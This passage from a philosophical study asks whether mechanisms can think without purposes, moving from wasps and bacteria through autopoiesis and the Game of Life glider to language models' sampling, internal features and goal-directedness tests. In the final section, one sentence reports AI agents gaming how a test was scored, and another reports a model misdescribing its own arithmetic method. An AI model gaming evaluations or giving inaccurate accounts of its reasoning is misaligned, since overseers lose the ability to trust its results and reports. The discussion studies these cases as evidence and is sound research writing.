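In *The Sphex Story* (2013), Keijzer traced the anecdote to the nineteenth-century French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. Fabre saw one wasp repeat her routine about forty times. When he later tried the experiment on another colony, he moved the cricket two or three times before the wasps dragged it straight into the burrow without checking. At another site, the wasps kept repeating the routine. Keijzer found that later studies, the last of them from 1985, also gave mixed results. Endless repetition was never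 the standard outcome, but writers on the mind mostly described only the wasp that kept repeating her routine.

Even the wasp's behaviour is weaker evidence of mindlessness than it looks. A parasite may get into the burrow while she is away, so checking again after an interruption makes some sense. People can think, and they may still go back several times in one evening to check that they locked the front door. The forty repetitions show that this wasp did not learn from this series of interruptions, but not what she could learn about finding prey or remembering where her burrow was.

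The wasps that stopped checking do not prove the opposite, because a very simple mechanism could produce the change. The urge to inspect the burrow might weaken a little each time, as CheA's response to an attractant fades, and recover overnight. To find out whether the wasps had learned that the burrow was safe, an experimenter could put a harmless insect inside it during one of the checks. If the urge had only faded, a wasp would probably drag the cricket in after the same number of interruptions as before, whereas a wasp that took account of what she found should keep checking for longer.

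According to Gough, Kiverstein worries that many researchers assume behaviour without cognition must be rigid. Gough agrees that this assumption is mistaken, but points out that correcting it does not help show that bacteria think. If flexible behaviour can occur without cognition, someone who denies that *E. coli* thinks can accept that it is flexible. The cell repeats the same two movements for its whole life, and uses them to find its way through gradients that none of its ancestors met.

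## A glider in the Game of Life and cognition without purpose

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela would have called *E. coli* cognitive simply because it is alive, and would have denied that it swims in order to find food. They thought purposes exist only in an observer's description. If they were right, a complete mechanical explanation of an organism can omit goals and still include everything cognition needs.

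### Machines that produce themselves

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980), Maturana recalls that the medical students he taught biology in Santiago always asked him what living things have had in common since life began. He could list features such as growth and reproduction, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living thing was.

He and Varela answered with the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produces its own components. The interactions of these components keep the network going and mark the machine off from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, proteins help make the membrane's fats, and the membrane keeps the proteins close enough together to go on reacting. A car is not autopoietic, because running it does not make pistons or doors. A crystal is not autopoietic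 either, because it is defined by how its atoms are arranged, not by a process that produces them.

Maturana and Varela distinguish a machine's organisation from its structure. A cell's organisation is the pattern of production that makes it a living cell. Its structure is the molecules it contains and the current relations between them. The structure changes all the time, but if the organisation stops, the cell disintegrates.

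Maturana also held that a system's own structure determines every change in it, a view known as structural determinism. On this view, an outside event can trigger a change but cannot determine what that change will be. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote his comparison with a tape recorder, in which someone who presses the button starts the machine but does not instruct it how to play. Maturana thought this was true of every physical system, including organisms.

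Maturana nevertheless held that every organism is cognitive, with or without a nervous system. In *Biology of Cognition* (1970), he writes that "living as a process is a process of cognition". He argues that an organism repeatedly passes through the same cycle of stages and needs certain conditions at each stage to reach the next. Its organisation therefore implies a prediction that those conditions will recur, and the organism falls apart if they do not. A nervous system lets an animal respond to relations among stimuli, as when a cat responds to a bird and not just to light, but Maturana thinks this only extends the cognition the animal already has. He and Varela later defined a system's cognitive domain as all the interactions it can enter without losing its identity.

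Maturana and Varela conclude that living things are "purposeless systems". In their account, a machine's organisation consists only of relations between components and rules for how they interact and change. A tadpole's present state and surroundings produce its next state. An observer may say that it is growing legs in order to live on land, but only because the observer has both the tadpole and the adult frog in mind. Talk of purposes can help a listener imagine how a machine works, as when we explain a corkscrew by saying what it is for, but it doesn't describe anything that makes the machine work.

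This conclusion does not follow just because an account of the parts leaves out purposes. A list of the chemical reactions in a cell leaves out autopoiesis too, yet Maturana and Varela think cells really are autopoietic. They can reply that autopoiesis is a relation among the reactions themselves, while a purpose relates the cell to some wider context that an observer chooses. That is plausible for the corkscrew but much less so for people, and Maturana and Varela mention themselves as organisms that appear to set a purpose in advance and work towards it. A woman who puts a pan of water on the stove to boil an egg has that aim even if nobody ever describes her.

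### The glider and its surroundings

Cells are too complicated for anyone to list all the interactions they can survive. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, looked for something simpler in John Conway's Game of Life, which Dennett had used to argue that patterns can be real in a deterministic world. Each square of the grid is live or dead and has eight neighbours. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives the rule in three parts:

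- A live square with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
- A live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

All the squares change at the same time. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that returns to its original shape after four steps, one square further along and one square further down:

```
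Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0, the top live square has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead square below the middle of the bottom row has three, so it comes alive. The pattern moves even though each square stays in place. *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) notes that gliders arise naturally from small random arrangements of live squares, so a glider need not have a designer.

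Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, treats the glider as a simple model of an autopoietic system because the states of its squares keep regenerating the pattern that produced them. He counts the dead squares that touch a live one as part of the glider, since the pattern would fail if they were live. The glider therefore has 22 squares, with 24 more immediately around it. Each of those 24 can be live or dead, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible immediate surroundings.

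Beer tried all of them, with the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether there was still a glider one step later. He did this for the glider's two shapes, which he calls the wedge (steps 0 and 2) and the rocket (steps 1 and 3). Rotations and reflections give 16 versions in all, but they don't affect the counts. The wedge survived 72,440 surroundings, or 0.43 per cent, and the rocket 22,496, or 0.13 per cent. Beer sorted these into six classes, which he named after colours, according to what the glider became:

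| Shape | Class | Surroundings | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wedge | Black | 8,320 | Continues as if the grid were empty |
| Wedge | Blue | 21,112 | Remains a wedge and keeps its direction |
| Wedge | Brown | 8,192 | Reverses direction |
| Wedge | Orange | 34,816 | Reverses direction, with a different orientation |
| Rocket | Grey | 15,456 | Continues as if the grid were empty |
| Rocket | Green | 7,040 | Remains a rocket and turns through a right angle |

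The black and grey classes share 1,148 surroundings, so there are 93,788 that at least one shape can survive.

A single live square near a glider can destroy it or leave it unaffected, depending on where the square lies. If it lies two places below the middle of the wedge's bottom row, the dead square in between has four live neighbours instead of three and does not come alive, so the next pattern is not a glider. If it lies two places above the wedge's top square, it dies at the next step without affecting the glider.

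Beer could also work out the size of each class from the rule. For the brown class, seven of the 24 squares must have particular states, 11 can have any state, and the other six must form one of four patterns. That gives 2¹¹ × 4 = 8,192 surroundings.

Beer, following Maturana and Varela, calls these transitions the glider's cognitive domain. He says they let us completely understand the glider's "epistemology". An observer can distinguish more than 16 million surroundings, but the glider responds in only six ways to those it survives.

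A glider that survives one step may not survive the next. When Beer let the surroundings change by the same rule, only 4,458 of the wedge's 72,440 survivable surroundings left a glider after two steps, and 2,241 left one after more than ten. Maturana and Varela call this mutual influence between a glider and its surroundings structural coupling. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) worked out every life a glider could have in sufficiently small grids.

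The counts also show why it is misleading to say that outside events only trigger changes. Blue surroundings leave a wedge moving but destroy a rocket, so the glider's structure matters. However, the same wedge can continue, reverse or disintegrate depending on its surroundings, so they help specify the result as much as its structure does. Beer says the two determine the change together.

### Knowing or merely lasting

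Beer admits that "cognitive" is a controversial word for these interactions, and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. The neutral phrase seems better, because the definition covers too much even in people. A man who sees a table and walks around it has interacted with the table without disintegrating, but so has a man who walks into it and bruises his shin. If we call both interactions cognition, we still need another word for what only the first man did.

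The glider also cannot make mistakes. An *E. coli* cell that swims towards a useless chemical has arguably made a mistake, and it can survive to make another. A glider stops existing when it meets surroundings outside its cognitive domain, and every interaction inside that domain counts equally as knowing. Maturana and Varela would answer that knowing is effective action, not accurate representation. But the glider does nothing to make its action effective. It continues towards a fatal arrangement of squares just as it would towards empty space, and if it turns away, it does so only because of squares it has already met.

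Beer points out that what has happened to a glider can affect its state, and therefore its later responses. The same is true of a dented car door, which will crumple differently in the next collision. The bacterium's methyl groups are a better example of memory, because the cell uses what they record to navigate.

*Evolutionary simulations of autopoietic cells with cognition* (Matsufuji and Narikiyo, 2015) treats autopoiesis and cognition as separate requirements for life, so a thing could produce itself without knowing anything. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer later described gliders as a toy model of "minimal persistent individuals," which fits what he had found. Gliders last in some surroundings and not in others, without purposes and, as far as the counts show, without cognition.

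This means that the glider is not an example of cognition without purposes, though it does not refute the claim that such cognition is possible. It is also unclear whether Maturana's own definition left purposes out. In *Biology of Cognition*, he described cognition as acting "with relevance to the maintenance of itself", and he called this maintenance the "function" of a living thing's organisation. Varela later made the closely related claim that organisms act for their own sake.

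### Kant's natural purposes

Immanuel Kant had described organisms in similar terms in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He called them natural purposes, meaning that their parts exist for the sake of one another and produce one another. A tree's leaves, for example, feed the tree that grows them. The wheels of a watch move one another but don't produce one another, and a broken watch does not repair itself. The watchmaker gives the watch its purpose, while the tree seems to organise itself for its own sake.

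Kant thought we must look for mechanical explanations of everything in nature, but that we cannot make sense of an organism without also judging it as if it were made for an end. He did not conclude that trees really have purposes. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes the result as an antinomy, or apparent contradiction, between mechanism and teleology. Kant resolved it by treating both as rules for investigating nature. Moss and Newman say he wanted a method that would let scientists take natural explanation as far as it could go. Segall (2026), in *Revitalizing the Life Sciences*, calls this an unstable position between mechanism and design by God.

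In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that biologists no longer need to describe organisms only "as if" they had purposes. Biologists had become used to treating purpose as something the observer adds, a view Varela himself once held. Weber and Varela argue that purpose is a real feature of living things, inseparable from the process by which an organism establishes its own identity. They drew partly on Jonas, who thought that metabolism gave animals needs that machines lack. Their approach has become known as enactivism, and enactivists hold that an organism brings about a world that is meaningful to it through its own activity. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) suggest that Hegel is a useful philosophical source for this approach.

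But if organisms have purposes because their parts produce and maintain one another, the glider seems to have them too. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul's *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* maps how the states of a glider's squares depend on one another. It finds 352 processes with 5,912 links between them, and all but 32 of the processes belong to the closed network. Each live square helps keep others live or dead, and they do the same for it. An enactivist can reply that nothing in the grid makes a square the way a cell makes a protein, so the glider only imitates self-production. But even a cell that did make its own parts might not act any differently when it was about to die.

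### Better and worse

Ezequiel Di Paolo raised this problem in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). An autopoietic system either keeps producing itself or disintegrates. That gives a standard for living and dying, but it doesn't explain how one situation could be better or worse than another for a system that is alive in both.

Suppose a cell dies if its store of sugar falls below 10 units. If it produces itself and does everything else the same way at 11 units as at 90, nothing about the cell distinguishes a dangerous state from a comfortable one. Another cell starts swimming when its store falls to 30 and stops when it rises to 60. Di Paolo calls this adaptivity, which is, in the words Beer quotes, an organism's capacity "to regulate itself with respect to the boundaries of its own viability". Di Paolo thinks only a system that is both adaptive and autopoietic can find things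 better or worse.

Beer was not convinced that adaptivity was a separate requirement. He argued that a glider's different states already amount to different valuations of its situation, since they affect what it can survive next. A glider in the wedge state can survive more than three times as many surroundings as one in the rocket state. But something can be in greater danger without treating its situation as worse, as a man might be when asleep in a burning house.

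Beer and colleagues make a better point about what adaptivity requires. They included the next 32 squares beyond the glider's immediate surroundings, and found that a glider survives in only about one in 800 of the arrangements that contain one. These outer squares help determine whether the glider survives, but they cannot affect it until later, so it cannot detect how close it is to destruction. However, an adaptive system does not need to detect this directly if it can respond to something that usually goes with it, as *E. coli* does when it responds to aspartate rather than to the prospect of starving.

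Adaptivity also explains why Ashby's homeostat, which changed its own settings when a magnet went out of range, seemed closer to having goals than the torpedo did. But Ashby chose the limits, and the machine would not have fallen apart if a magnet had crossed them. The limit for Di Paolo's cell is the point at which it can no longer make itself, so nobody has to choose it. This is a good account of how a purpose could belong to the system itself, and it doesn't require the cell to be indeterministic. It explains very little about belief, however, since a cell can regulate its sugar without representing anything as true.

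### A candle flame and a bacterium

Evan Thompson's version of enactivism, in *Mind in Life* (2007), goes beyond the claim that things can be better or worse for an organism. He thinks that a system whose processes form a closed loop emerges as a self, and that its surroundings become a world with significance for it. His example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, whose movement affects what it senses and vice versa. Sucrose is food only in relation to the bacterium's metabolism, so Thompson says that it has a meaning or value in the bacterium's world that chemistry alone does not give it.

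Villalobos and Ward object that this brings human-like purposes back into nature. We do not think a river has somewhere to go or that lightning chooses its path, and they ask what justifies speaking differently about a bacterium. Enactivists rely partly on our own experience of living. We are organisms that act for purposes, so enactivists ask why we should assume other organisms do not. Villalobos and Ward concentrate on the other part of the enactivist case, the claim that the closed loop itself makes the bacterium a self directed towards a world.

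They compare the loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. We can say that the bacterium's senses guide its movements or that its movements produce what it senses, and nothing in the loop makes either one the start. An observer divides the loop into organism and environment and then sees one part as directed at the other. Maturana had similarly concluded that an organism operating as a closed system cannot distinguish inside from outside.

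Thompson can also appeal to the fact that a bacterium interacts with some chemicals and is unaffected by others. But a candle flame is selective too, since it needs oxygen or another gas that supports burning and is unaffected by nitrogen and argon. The flame also changes the air that keeps it burning. Villalobos and Ward say this is no reason to think the flame values oxygen. If neither a closed loop nor selective interaction is enough for purpose, enactivists must explain why the two together are enough.

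The flame is a good counterexample to the claim about food. Petrol is fuel only in relation to an engine, but that doesn't give the engine a point of view. The argument about the circle is weaker. If the bacterium dies, the sucrose remains, so the parts of the loop are not equivalent in every respect. An enactivist can use this difference to say which part has something at stake, but the difference isn't enough by itself, because the room also remains when the candle goes out.

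Adaptivity does separate the flame from the bacterium. The flame shrinks as the oxygen runs low but does nothing that tends to restore its supply, whereas the bacterium changes its swimming in a way that usually brings it more food. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but choose not to discuss it, so their argument does not refute Di Paolo's version. They also say the enactivists' attitude might be justified on other grounds.

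The naturalistic attitude, as Villalobos and Ward call it, assumes that natural phenomena occur without goals or intentions. But people are natural phenomena, and Villalobos and Ward state the purpose of their own paper. If that statement is true, at least one natural phenomenon has purposes, and which others do is a question for investigation. Someone might reply that human purposes are also only descriptions, but they would then have to explain what people are doing when they choose to describe something.

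So a reasonable position between Thompson's and Maturana's is that a bacterium can have goals of its own, in the sense that it regulates itself in ways that help keep it alive. Having such goals does not require a human-like wish, and it does not show that the bacterium experiences its surroundings as meaningful. Barandiaran and Rama's account of habits extends this kind of purpose from survival to behaviour.

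### Small worlds and large ones

Others who build on autopoiesis conclude that no computer could be cognitive. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, begin by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has already defined the possible states and moves. A fox that hears a rustle in the grass is in a large world. The sound might be a mouse, a dog or the wind, and most of what the fox could attend to doesn't matter. The fox must work out what the problem is before it can solve it by following rules.

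Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm never has to do this, because it can handle only problems that its rules already define. An organism can do it because it has goals, and things are relevant to it if they help or hinder those goals. Its goals are its own because it must keep producing itself or die, whereas a computer has only purposes that someone outside it has imposed. They also claim that no algorithm can completely capture how an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities around it continually shape one another. They conclude that agency and cognition are not computational, even in bacteria.

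Mutual dependence alone doesn't make a process uncomputable. The equation *x* = 1 + *x*/2 defines *x* in terms of itself, and its solution is 2. The glider's processes also depend on one another in a closed network, yet a short program can calculate every step. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the glider's squares have only two possible states, while organisms keep creating new kinds of goals and opportunities. But gliders aren't written into the rule of the Game of Life, and people had to discover them by running it. A fixed list of basic states can allow many new things at a higher level. To show that organisms are different, one would have to show that no such list could account for all their possibilities, not just that the lists biologists have written so far don't.

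Their inclusion of bacteria causes another problem. *E. coli* inherits a pathway that responds to aspartate, so it does not work out for itself that aspartate matters. If this counts as recognising what is relevant, it is hard to see why a robot could not do the same through a pathway that an engineer designed. If it does not count, it is doubtful that the bacterium does what Jaeger and colleagues say all organisms do. They can still point out that the bacterium's life depends on its responses and the robot's existence does not, but that is a difference in what is at stake, not in whether the process is computational.

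Jaeger and colleagues have a stronger argument when they distinguish simulating a process from being one. They accept that an algorithm can approximate what an organism does, but deny that the organism is therefore carrying out a computation. Searle similarly pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. A program that calculated every reaction in a bacterium would not need sugar, so it would not have the bacterium's needs. But this argument about programs leaves open whether people could build a physical machine that had needs. Maturana and Varela thought they could, arguing that if living things are autopoietic machines, people could in principle make them.

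Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would not follow that a deterministic mechanism cannot think. Jaeger and colleagues say physical processes are rarely deterministic in the way algorithms are. But an organism could be deterministic without being computable, like the brain process Penrose looked for.

Their argument bears more directly on whether cognition requires goals, because they hold that nothing can be relevant to a system that wants nothing. This seems right about food and danger, but relevance to a question may be different. A woman reading a detective story can see that the gardener's muddy boots are relevant to who killed the colonel, even if nothing in her life depends on the answer and she is bored enough to want to stop reading. So she can recognise what matters to a question without caring about the answer, but this doesn't show that something which had never wanted anything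 could learn to do the same.

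## A language model with and without goals

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can also explain why the gardener's muddy boots matter, but it is much harder to say whether it has ever wanted anything. This makes it a better test than a glider of whether a mechanism can think without goals. These models also usually give different answers when someone asks the same thing twice, which again raises the question of what chance adds.

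### From a text to the next token

Before a model can continue a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds them using other numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in human-written text. Later training makes the model more useful in conversation. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

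The last layer gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If *z* is a token's score, its probability is e^(*z*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression for all the tokens. *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the" and only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
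| mat | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| sofa | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| roof | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A separate step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Rajcic and Søgaard count this step among a model's "bells and whistles", since the model itself produces only the probabilities. The step involves chance when the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Even then, the program usually gets its random numbers from a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so it needs no random numbers and the procedure is deterministic in principle.

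In practice the answers can still differ. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) also reports this result. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

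The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch changes how the server groups its additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the answers differ mainly because demand on the servers varies, which changes the batch size. When the lab made the grouping independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers matched.

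This variation is not evidence against determinism, because the other people's requests are part of the server's state, and a user who knows only her own request doesn't know the whole state.

### Turing's random element

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing discussed computers with a "random element". He noted that people sometimes described such a machine as having free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. He added that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine without one can produce a similar effect by basing its choices on the digits of π.

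Turing thought that a learning machine should probably include a random element. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine could work upwards from 51 until it reached 81, or it could try numbers at random. Working in order can be slow if the search begins with a long stretch that has no solutions.

Sampling can help a language model in the same way, since ten different attempts at a proof are more likely to include a good one than ten identical attempts. But the digits of π would work as well as dice. The program applies the temperature after the last layer has produced the scores, so the scores for a given text are the same at every temperature. So if the model understands the question about the boots, it does so before anything random happens.

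### The argument from ordinary observation

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a dispute between people who credit these models with something like human cognition and people who see only shallow pattern matching. They trace it to older disagreements about what language and cognition are. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, try to avoid starting from any theory of the mind. They start from what people notice when they use ChatGPT:

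1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows about the topic, and anything that knows something also believes it.
3. Answering is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals.
4. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They call the conclusion the Whole Hog Thesis. They claim only that it is reasonable to rely on the links in the second and third steps unless something counts against them, not that the links necessarily hold. A teacher relies on one of these links whenever she sets a test to find out what her pupils know.

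The most common reply is that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever answer that being a basketball player doesn't make Michael Jordan just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is still worth a hundred dollars. A critic might add that predicting text fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has conceded the point, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed that the model understands nothing. This seems right, and it resembles the best reply to Malcolm, that a full neural explanation of the man's climb doesn't show that he never wanted his hat.

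The first step of the argument is more doubtful. Block's lookup table and Searle's room are meant to answer questions without understanding them. Cappelen and Dever reply that such cases show only that the evidence could mislead us. If we see Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent.

But the sight of Jones is good evidence because innocent people rarely stand over corpses with knives. If we learn that we have walked onto a film set, the same sight is very weak evidence. Similarly, a language model learned from text by people who understood what they wrote, so we have reason to expect sensible answers from it whether or not it understands them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which examines arguments that try to debunk claims about the minds of language models, discusses this kind of alternative explanation but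 does not find such arguments decisive. They do mean that we need evidence that would be surprising if the model only repeated patterns, and some of the best comes from inside the models.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on how models work internally. They used a second, more readable network to find features, which are patterns of activity that tend to occur with a particular word or idea.

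Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so it partly worked the answer out and partly relied on a shortcut.

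The model's state for Texas contributes to an answer by combining with other information, as the bookkeeper's belief about an invoice does and a stored reply in Block's tree of conversations does not. Cappelen and Dever doubt that this kind of research can reveal a model's mental states, but it does give us a reason to distinguish the model from the tree. Their own argument from conversation cannot provide such a reason.

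Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use similar research to argue that language models meet the conditions set by each of the main philosophical theories of representation, including teleosemantics. In one of the best-known experiments, a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, and changing that record changed the moves it predicted. However, Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether language models have the stable tendencies to act that beliefs and desires normally produce.

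### What the model's states are about

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages the islanders send each other. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander itself. Its small talk is convincing, but when she says a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has no idea what to suggest. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn what words mean from their form alone.

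Present models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the example now overstates the difference in behaviour, as Descartes's language test did. The claim about meaning is separate. A model trained only on text is connected to hamburgers through the people who wrote about them, much as we are connected to Descartes, and we can still think about him. But we have met other people, which gave us something to build on. It is still disputed whether a system can start with only text, though many recent models also learn from pictures.

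Teleosemantics suggests a more precise objection. Training favoured weights that predicted what people write, and people write many false things. If the model's states are for predicting text, a model that correctly predicts a popular myth has made no mistake. Later training gives some reason to disagree, since people reward answers that are true, or at least look true to them. This uncertainty about what the states are for resembles the uncertainty over whether a frog's signal means "food" or "small dark moving thing". It makes the content of the model's states hard to specify, but it is weaker evidence that they represent nothing.

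Other critics start from rationality. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) cites an argument by Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang that thinkers are rational by nature, that ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence, and that it therefore does not think. Cappelen and Dever partly answer this by arguing that poor performance doesn't show that a mind is absent. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they think. But Stoljar and Zhang's argument concerns how a system responds to evidence, and a model could give good answers without responding well to evidence.

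Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the total was near 92, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. It resembles the juror who could recite the fingerprint evidence although the defendant's tattoos had convinced him. But the model's answer did depend on the right figures, and only its account of the method was wrong. People also misdescribe how they reached a conclusion, so the mistaken account is not a good reason to deny that the model was adding.

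*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends learning from research on animals, where scientists already look for cognition in creatures built very differently from us. We should also expect a model's abilities to be uneven. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views contain assumptions based on humans. One of these may be that anything that can draw inferences has purposes of its own.

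### Whether models use the abilities they have

People already explain what AI systems do by their motives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that an attack by OpenAI's agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how a test was scored. To know whether such explanations are more than convenient, we need to separate a model's goals from its abilities, since a model may fail at a task because it isn't pursuing it or because it is bad at it.

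Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources to achieve a given goal. Their score is

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result with the same abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error was therefore 0.8 centimetres for one reading and 0.2 centimetres for the average of 16.

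A tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 centimetres tall on average. If a model measures well enough to build a 17-centimetre tower but builds one of only 16 centimetres, its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. To estimate the best possible result, the researchers gave the model each part of the task separately and simulated how it would do on the full task if it performed each part equally well there.

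They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or carry out a plan despite random errors and distractions. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them.

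Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may still reflect another goal, since companies also train models to keep their answers short.

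A high score doesn't show that a goal belongs to the system. A program with one fixed routine, which measured every block 100 times and stacked the two tallest, would score 1 because it always does as well as it can. The test measures how fully a model pursues the task in its instructions, not whether anything matters to the model or whether it has goals that nobody gave it.

### The rhyme before the line

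Intentions involve more than using one's abilities. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, explains that an intention stores the result of a decision and commits a person to it, which limits what else she can plan. Someone who decides to walk to the bakery, for example, can buy only what she can carry home. He adds that people expect someone with an intention to monitor her progress and change course if she meets an obstacle.

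Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that work partly like a stored decision. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

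The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases, usually changing the rest of the line to fit. In the rabbit poem, this kind of intervention worked only at the end of the first line. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

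Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. An inner state must cause the model both to produce a later word and to prepare for it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already have a state for Austin that will produce "Austin" two tokens later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the state hasn't caused any preparation.

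Hanna and Ameisen tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model must account for the word that follows. The smallest models in the Qwen-3 family always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. When they removed that model's features for the planned word, it did worse on those cases. Some smaller models that had failed did much better when they made these features five times as strong.

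The same models did little planning when writing poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom prepared the rest of the line for it. So we can't assume that every language model writes verse the way the model behind the rabbit poem did. Even in that poem, the chosen word is a very modest goal, because it lasts for one line and the experiment doesn't show the model checking whether it has succeeded.

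### A map inside the model

A purposive explanation usually cites a belief as well as a desire. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to study both in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They asked the model to move one square at a time to a goal in grids 7 to 15 squares wide, most of which had walls. The model chose worse moves in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to how well it chose.

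In some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it always collected the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained another program to reconstruct the grid from the model's inner states. The reconstructed maps were about 70 to 75 per cent accurate, and they usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one. This suggests that when the model makes a wrong move, it is often still pursuing the goal but relying on an inaccurate map of the grid.

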